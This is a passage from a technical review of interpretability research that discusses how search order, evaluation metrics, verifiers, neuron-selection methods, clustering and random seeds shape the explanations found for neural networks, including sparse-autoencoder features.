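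Retraining the models made most explanations score worse. On BoolQ, local search's comprehensiveness fell from 72.8 to 47.8. On SNLI, its sufficiency score, where lower is better, rose from −1.7 to 14.2. Hase and colleagues conclude that the measures are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs, where a search can more easily find words that push the model's confidence to an extreme. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change in the models, which may have learned to use more of the words. With the retrained models, local search still had the best average score in all but one comparison, so its advantage didn't depend on unfamiliar inputs.

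### Weak search or a different definition?

Later work confirmed that explicit search could beat the usual scoring methods. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search to rank the words of film reviews for a classifier based on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The search built rankings from the most important word down, keeping the best 100 partial rankings at each step. It aimed to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every possible number of words. Beam search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME and 0.481 for integrated gradients. Zhou and Shah did not retrain the model on incomplete sentences, so the concern about unfamiliar inputs applies here too.

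Zhou and Shah draw the broader conclusion that every measure defines its own best explanation. For example, removing each word separately gives the best possible ranking under a measure based only on whether removing the top word changes the prediction. Two methods can therefore disagree because one searched badly or because they optimize different measures.

Hase and colleagues discuss an example in which better search would not help. A model determines whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer "more 8s" could return a single 8, although the model counted every digit. Critics had used this example against search methods. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its objective, and that finding which digits the model used requires a different objective.

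The four-word review shows how two reasonable definitions can conflict:

| Chosen words | Prediction from these words alone | Prediction without them |
|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | Positive | Positive |
| "not", "never" | Not positive | Not positive |

Sufficiency favours the first pair and comprehensiveness favours the second. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of three common measures can disagree in this way. The third measure, infidelity, tests whether the words' scores predict changes in the output. For instance, if two words score 0.3 and 0.2, removing both should lower the output by 0.5.

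A reversal that is possible in theory may matter little in practice. In Zhou and Shah's experiment, the same beam-search rankings beat every other method on sufficiency and comprehensiveness separately, so the two measures hardly conflicted for that model.

To find out why two explanations differ, researchers can hold constant the measure, the way of hiding words and the number of words, and then search for longer. If the lower-scoring method then matches the other, its search was too weak. If each explanation still scores higher on its own measure, the definitions differ, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. Shanklin and colleagues discuss American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Sufficient reasons would show an applicant what was enough to cause the rejection, but someone who wants to be accepted next time needs to know which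 changes would reverse it.

### The same guarantee with three times as many pixels

Verified explanations make the effect of search order easier to see because they use a fixed definition of an explanation and guarantee that the result meets it. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) looks for a set of pixels that determines an image's classification. If those pixels stay the same, changing each of the others by up to a chosen limit ε cannot alter the predicted class.

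1. VeriX puts the pixels in some order and starts with an empty list of irrelevant pixels.
2. It takes the next pixel and asks a verifier whether the class could change if that pixel and all the irrelevant ones varied by up to ε.
3. If the class can't change, the pixel joins the irrelevant list. Otherwise it becomes part of the explanation and stays fixed.

VeriX uses greedy deletion, with a verifier to test whether each pixel can be dropped. The test is monotonic because fixing another pixel only reduces what can vary. A single pass therefore leaves no pixel or group of pixels that could be dropped, provided the verifier returns a result for every query. The VeriX paper calls the result "optimal", but testing the pixels in another order may give a much smaller explanation.

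VeriX normally tests the least sensitive pixels first. It measures sensitivity by setting each pixel to zero or inverting it and recording how much the model's confidence changes. On MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, this order gave explanations of 180.6 pixels on average, compared with 294.2 for a random order. On traffic signs (GTSRB), the averages were much closer, at 357.0 and 383.5. The team also tried 100 random orders on each of ten digits, and the sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation.

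The verifier also affects the size of the explanations. With a faster verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", the MNIST explanations grew from 180.6 to 330.8 pixels, because VeriX has to keep any pixel it can't prove irrelevant.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) identified a weakness in the sensitivity order, which ignores ε. Changing a dark pixel from 0.02 to zero barely changes the image, so the pixel looks unimportant even if the explanation would let it vary by 0.1. The paper's system, VeriX+, instead calculates how low the predicted class's score could fall if each pixel varied by ε, and first tests the pixels that could lower it least. For one traffic-sign network, this reduced the average explanation from 569.0 to 355.8 pixels. For a similar MNIST network, it made little difference (105.7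 to 100.8).

VeriX+ also tests pixels in batches by binary search, which saves time without changing the explanation. An alternative procedure, QuickXplain, can change the explanation. With the old order, QuickXplain reduced the traffic-sign explanations from 569.0 to 506.0 pixels, but with the new order it reduced them by only half a pixel, because that order had left almost nothing to improve.

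De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, compared four orders using the same networks and verifier. Two came from VeriX and VeriX+. The other two, from their own system FaVeX, rank pixels by how far the predicted class's lead over its rivals could shrink. FaVeX-IBP estimates this with a cheap method and α-FaVeX with a more expensive one. The table gives the average number of pixels in an explanation, for networks with two hidden layers of 10 or 50 neurons each:

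| Order | MNIST, 10 | GTSRB, 10 | MNIST, 50 | GTSRB, 50 | CIFAR-10, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 91.3 | 737.0 | 94.0 | 851.6 | 310.6 |
| VeriX+ | 72.1 | 357.3 | 77.5 | 289.6 | 222.7 |
| FaVeX-IBP | 70.9 | 355.5 | 82.7 | 287.3 | 221.0 |
| α-FaVeX | 79.9 | 352.3 | 102.4 | 287.0 | 204.2 |

On traffic signs with the larger network, the VeriX order kept about three times as many pixels as the other orders, although every explanation had the same guarantee. A reader who saw only its 852-pixel explanation might conclude that the network relied on most of the image. No order always gave the smallest explanations. α-FaVeX did so for traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, but it gave the largest for MNIST with the 50-neuron network.

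The guarantee becomes less useful in larger networks because the verifier often runs out of time. For a network with about 230,000 activations, the standard method took more than seven hours per CIFAR-10 image. It found no case in which changing a kept pixel altered the class, so it could not show that any of those pixels mattered. De Palma and colleagues therefore separate the pixels the verifier has shown to matter from those it could not decide. Their method took under two hours per image and confirmed an average of 467 pixels, with another 266 undecided. The order also affects this split. On MNIST, the VeriX order gave 123 confirmed and 424 undecided pixels, compared with 197 and 233 for VeriX+.

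### Why the smallest explanation is hard to find

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set. In their version, each feature is 0 or 1, and a set is sufficient if fixing it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. They compared three kinds of model:

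| Model | Checking one set | Finding a smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (one weighted sum) | Fast | Fast |
| Free binary decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | Fast | NP-complete |
| Multilayer perceptron | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Fast" means in polynomial time. For a multilayer perceptron, even checking a proposed set is hard. One counterexample shows that the set is not sufficient, but there may be no short proof that it is sufficient.

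Finding a smallest set combines two hard tasks, searching for a set of at most k features and checking that it works for every combination of the other features' values. Problems of this form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in this class would remain hard even if a verifier could complete every check instantly. With such a verifier, VeriX would need only one check per pixel to find a set from which no pixel could be removed, but a smaller set might still exist.

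A perceptron is easier because each feature contributes a fixed amount. Suppose four features all equal 1, their weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the prediction is positive if the total is at least 6. The features outside the explanation could all become 0, so the weights inside it must add up to at least 6. Greedy deletion that starts with the smallest weight removes 1 and 2 and keeps 4 and 3, which is the smallest possible set. If it starts with the largest weight, it removes 4 and then has to keep the other three. Sorting the features from smallest to largest weight therefore gives the right deletion order.

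In a deeper network, a feature's effect depends on the others, so a ranking made in advance may be wrong. Because the test is monotonic, greedy deletion still reaches a smallest set if it tries all the features outside that set first, whereas no order worked for the six-node XOR circuit. But finding an order that works is as hard as finding a smallest set.

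## Choosing groups of neurons and learned features

Researchers also search within a layer for the neurons that represent a property, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. In the studies of BERT below, a neuron is one of the 768 numbers that a layer produces for each word. These neurons form 294,528 pairs and about 10^79 groups of 50, so researchers again need shortcuts:

- *Ranking* scores each neuron separately and takes the highest scorers.
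- *Greedy addition* starts with the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron helps the current group most.
- *Sparse probing* fits a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's internal values, and lets it use only a few neurons.
- *Clustering* puts neurons together if they tend to be active or important on the same inputs.

### When the best neuron is not in the best pair

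Suppose three neurons take these values on six words:

| Word | Tense | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Present | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Present | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Past | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Past | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Past | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A single cut-off classifies five words correctly using A, four using B and three using C, which is no better than guessing. Greedy addition therefore starts with A. Adding B doesn't help, because words 3 and 5 differ in tense but have the same values of A and B. Adding C doesn't help either, because words 3 and 6 also differ in tense but have the same values of A and C.

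The best pair is B and C, since B − C is 0 for every present-tense word and 1 for every past-tense word. C carries no information about tense by itself, but it measures something else that affects B, so a classifier can subtract C from B to remove that effect. Ranking also misses this pair, because it puts C last and picks A and B. A search that could swap neurons would find the best pair by replacing A with C.

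### Greedy addition with a single trained probe

Greedy addition is slow if every candidate group needs its own classifier. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way would require training about 37,000 classifiers. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided this by assuming that the neurons' activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution for each value of the property, such as past or present tense. For each tense, they estimated every neuron's average activation and how each pair of neurons varies together. To test a group, they used the estimates for the neurons in it.

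Across 36 languages, about 35 BERT neurons were enough to capture most of the information the probe could extract about a grammatical property. In fastText, an older system that gives a word the same numbers in every context, about ten were enough. The smallest sufficient groups may be smaller, because greedily adding neurons can include unnecessary ones.

The Gaussian assumption also made the search miss useful neurons. A pair of fastText neurons was informative about singular and plural in Portuguese, but their values did not fit a Gaussian, so the team found them only by fitting a different distribution. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) later offered another way to train one probe that works for any group of neurons.

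### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by how accurately a classifier predicts the property from the top-ranked ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) point out that this mixes up the quality of the ranking with that of the classifier. They separated the two by pairing each classifier with rankings from other methods and with random and reversed rankings.

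One study compared three ways of ranking neurons in a multilingual version of BERT. The first used the weights of a linear classifier, the second used the greedy Gaussian method, and the third measured how much each neuron's average activation differs between values of the property. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one of the two classifiers (linear or Gaussian) did better with a random or even reversed ranking than the other did with its own.

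The linear classifier was more accurate with the greedy Gaussian ranking than with its own when groups were small, but less accurate when they were larger. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that greedy addition considers every option for the first neuron but a shrinking share of the possible groups as it adds more, so it becomes more likely to miss the best group.

### Information the model does not use

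A classifier can find information in neurons even if the model doesn't use that information. To test for this, Antverg and Belinkov shifted the top neurons from their average for one value of the property towards their average for another, then had the model predict a word. They counted a change as successful if the model predicted the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes".

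The table averages their main results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, each at three layers:

| Ranking | Successful changes | Neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in averages | 36% | 44 |
| Linear classifier | 32% | 79 |
| Greedy Gaussian | 25% | 96 |

The greedy Gaussian ranking had given the best accuracy for small groups, but it had the weakest effect in this test. The test favours ranking by the difference in averages, because it shifts each neuron in proportion to that difference. This doesn't explain why the greedy method also did worse than the linear classifier.

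The form of the intervention mattered even more. For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons produced successful changes 37% of the time. Setting the same neurons to zero produced no successful changes and caused errors of any kind only 1% of the time. A researcher who only set neurons to zero might conclude that the model doesn't use them.

### Simple rankings against an optimal search

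Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, compared quick rankings with an exact search for the best sparse probe. They used seven Pythia models and more than 100 properties, such as whether a text is in French or is Python code. The neurons in this study are the units inside MLP layers. The table gives the average F1 score on new data, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

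| Selection method | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Difference in averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Weights of a larger classifier | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Optimal search | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

The optimal search was only about one percentage point better than the simplest ranking, and with eight neurons it did slightly worse than another quick method. Single-neuron scores therefore seem nearly good enough.

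However, the optimal search considered only the 50 neurons with the largest difference in averages, out of as many as 16,384 in a layer. In the six-word example, neuron C has the same average for both tenses, so this filter would rank it last and the search might never test the best pair. The search also had a one-minute limit, which it often reached with larger groups. The experiment therefore shows that exact search adds little after this filter, but it doesn't show how good the best group in the whole layer would be.

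Gurnee and colleagues also found that ablating single neurons that encode facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest that the model had already computed the fact elsewhere, or that other neurons could make up for the loss, as backup attention heads do.

### Do the rankings agree?

Classifier accuracy is a weak test because many groups of neurons score well on it. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, found that 30 random BERT neurons predicted a word's part of speech with 81% accuracy, compared with 91–95% for neurons chosen by four ranking methods. They therefore proposed judging a method by how well its choice of neurons agrees with the choices of other methods.

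They compared the top 10 to 50 neurons chosen by six methods. The neurons chosen by difference in averages included up to 66% of those chosen by a classifier that combined two penalties on large weights. If the two groups are the same size, the shared neurons make up 49% of all the neurons in either group. The combined-penalty classifier shared up to 64% of its neurons with a classifier that used only the first penalty, but a classifier that used only the second shared at most 29% with any other method. Random groups shared less than 3%.

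The greedy Gaussian method agreed least with the others. Fan and colleagues treat this as a reason for caution, but a method that chooses neurons for how well they work together should sometimes disagree with methods that score each neuron separately. In the six-word example, the best pair shares only one neuron with the pair that ranking picks. As Fan and colleagues acknowledge, judging methods by their agreement can also favor similar methods over one that has found something different.

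The more recent *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods of finding neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are specific to one language, and tests what those neurons do. LAPE, an established method, checks how often each neuron's value is positive in each language. The paper's own method compares the whole range of those values.

For English, LAPE chose 61 neurons and the new method chose 188. Replacing the neurons' values with their averages for other languages raised the model's loss on English text by 0.004 for LAPE's neurons and by 1.466 for the new method's. But setting the new method's neurons to zero raised the loss by only 0.011. Most of them have a slightly negative average on English text, so zero is close to their normal value.

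The neurons that both methods chose had the most concentrated effects on their own language. This supports treating agreement as evidence for a neuron, but the English neurons that LAPE missed show that disagreement is not good evidence against one.

The results also depend on the sample of text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons between two language models and found that the set of matches became more stable as the sample grew from a thousand to 100 million tokens. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) deals with this kind of noise by repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting a set of candidate concepts for each neuron.

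### Clustering neurons

The groups that clustering produces can depend on the random seed, the number of groups and the measure of similarity. Suppose three neurons have importance scores of 0, 4 and 8. K-means, a common clustering method, starts from random centres, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. With two groups, it can settle on {0, 4} and {8}, or on {0} and {4, 8}. Both groupings fit the scores equally well, so the random start determines whether the top group has one neuron or two. With three groups, the top group always has one neuron.

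*NEAT* (2025) uses k-means on such scores to find neurons responsible for a concept, then switches off the top group. Because each neuron has just one score, k-means can only divide the ranking into bands and can't detect that two neurons work well together.

Researchers also have no neutral way to set the number of groups. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) clusters learned features (explained in the next part). It chooses the number of groups partly by how highly a language model rates their descriptions, so the number depends partly on which groups are easy to describe.

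The language-neuron paper tested several similarity measures. Four that compare the shapes of two distributions gave nearly identical sets of neurons, but two that also depend on the size of the activations gave different sets. The results also depended on whether languages could share a group. Only 27 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B counted as specific to Chinese, and disrupting them had almost no effect on Chinese text. Disrupting the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24.

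The largest of these clustering studies is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups in Llama-3.1-8B without choosing any behaviours in advance:

1. For each of ten million prompts, they used gradients to pick the five most important neurons in each layer.
2. They linked two neurons if both appeared on the same prompts much more often than chance would predict.
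3. An algorithm called Leiden divided the resulting network into groups. A setting called the resolution controls how tightly linked a group must be, so higher values give smaller groups.
4. On new prompts, they checked that removing a group changed the prediction, and that keeping the group while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers preserved it.

At any single resolution, groups passed these tests on at most 5.7% of prompts, even when a group had to account for only one layer's contribution. Combining six resolutions raised this to 10.3%, compared with 3% for random groups. Shilov and colleagues also report that the results are sensitive to the data used to build the network. Leiden visits neurons in random order, so the groups can also depend on the seed. At each resolution, a neuron can belong to only one group, so a neuron with several functions may be separated from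 some of the neurons it works with.

One of the groups has six neurons that make the model predict a word starting with a vowel after "an". The team tested all 64 subsets, with every other neuron in those layers off except four that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts. The table shows how far the predictions moved from the full model's, where N14 is a neuron in layer 14, N5 one in layer 5 and N12 one in layer 12:

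| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| N14 | 0.68 |
| N14 and N5 | 0.07 |
| N5 and N12 | About 0.2 |
| All except N14 and N5 | 0.65 |
| All except N14 | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

Greedy addition works well here because it starts with N14, the best single neuron, and adding N5 then restores almost all of the behaviour. But removing any one neuron from the full group has almost no effect, so greedy removal could easily discard N14 first. Whether the search adds or removes neurons can therefore determine whether the final group includes N14.

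A group that copies words from earlier in the text is less redundant. Removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Learning a dictionary of features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Shilov and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Nick Cammarata that much of this apparent mixing comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. If he is right, neurons would be a better starting point than the superposition explanation implies.

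A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover the features by learning a dictionary of them. If h is the list of numbers inside the model, the SAE computes

features = σ(W₁h + b₁)

reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

The function σ sets most features to zero, and each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in the model's activations. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ so that a few active features reconstruct h closely. Some SAEs add a penalty for active features, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest. For GPT-2 small, an SAE might describe the 768 numbers in h with 64 active features out of 16,384.

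Dictionary training starts from random weights and its loss has many local minima, so different seeds can produce different dictionaries, much as different random starts lead to different circuit masks.

### What changes when only the seed changes

Earlier work, including *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that SAE training was robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement across seeds. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

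The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two dictionaries. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the weights that detect features or the weights that write them, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. At that threshold, the directions of two paired features can differ by up to about 46 degrees.

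Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared only 42% of them. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs. This helps explain the earlier results, because those studies used smaller dictionaries with a sparsity penalty.

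Many unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when the feature was active, but the feature's partner in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. A clear description therefore doesn't show that another run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

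Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 to measure how often each feature recurs. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of runs. Paulo and Belrose found a lower rate, but they used larger dictionaries and a different model, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

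They also compared types of SAE. Explained variance measures how well an SAE reconstructs the model's activations:

| Type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

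The most stable type of SAE reconstructed the activations worst, so stability alone is a poor reason to choose one. But JumpReLU matched the best TopK result with about a third as many unstable features, so the choice of method accounts for some of the instability. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the features in a TopK SAE were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

Good performance doesn't guarantee that the same features will recur. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also makes this point about SAEs trained on less data.

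### Wrong features or alternative divisions?

An unmatched feature may be an error, but it may also belong to one of several good ways to divide the same information. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. One SAE could learn features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could learn features at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can describe every point on the circle, but the closest features from the two sets are 60 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity is 0.5, so the matching test would count all six as unmatched.

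Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. Individual unstable features rarely recurred across runs, but together they covered a similar region of activation space each time. The team reproduced the pattern with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, while features from the plane recurred only about 25% of the time.

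The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial data. The region has an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, so two runs could share it without dividing up the same concepts. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way. A more direct test is whether a few features in a second dictionary can together reproduce when and how strongly an unmatched feature is active.

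Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. They were active less than half as often as stable ones, and more of them responded to fragments of words. To allow for this, the team removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the stable features still harmed the predictions much more.

Recurrence can help researchers detect features that reflect the SAE more than the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, but automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. A researcher who checked only those scores might not notice that the model was untrained.

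The team also pooled features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. But if a region can be divided in many equally good ways, the features from each division will rarely recur, and this method will tend to discard them all. Keeping only the edges found in most circuits has the same weakness when three heads are interchangeable.
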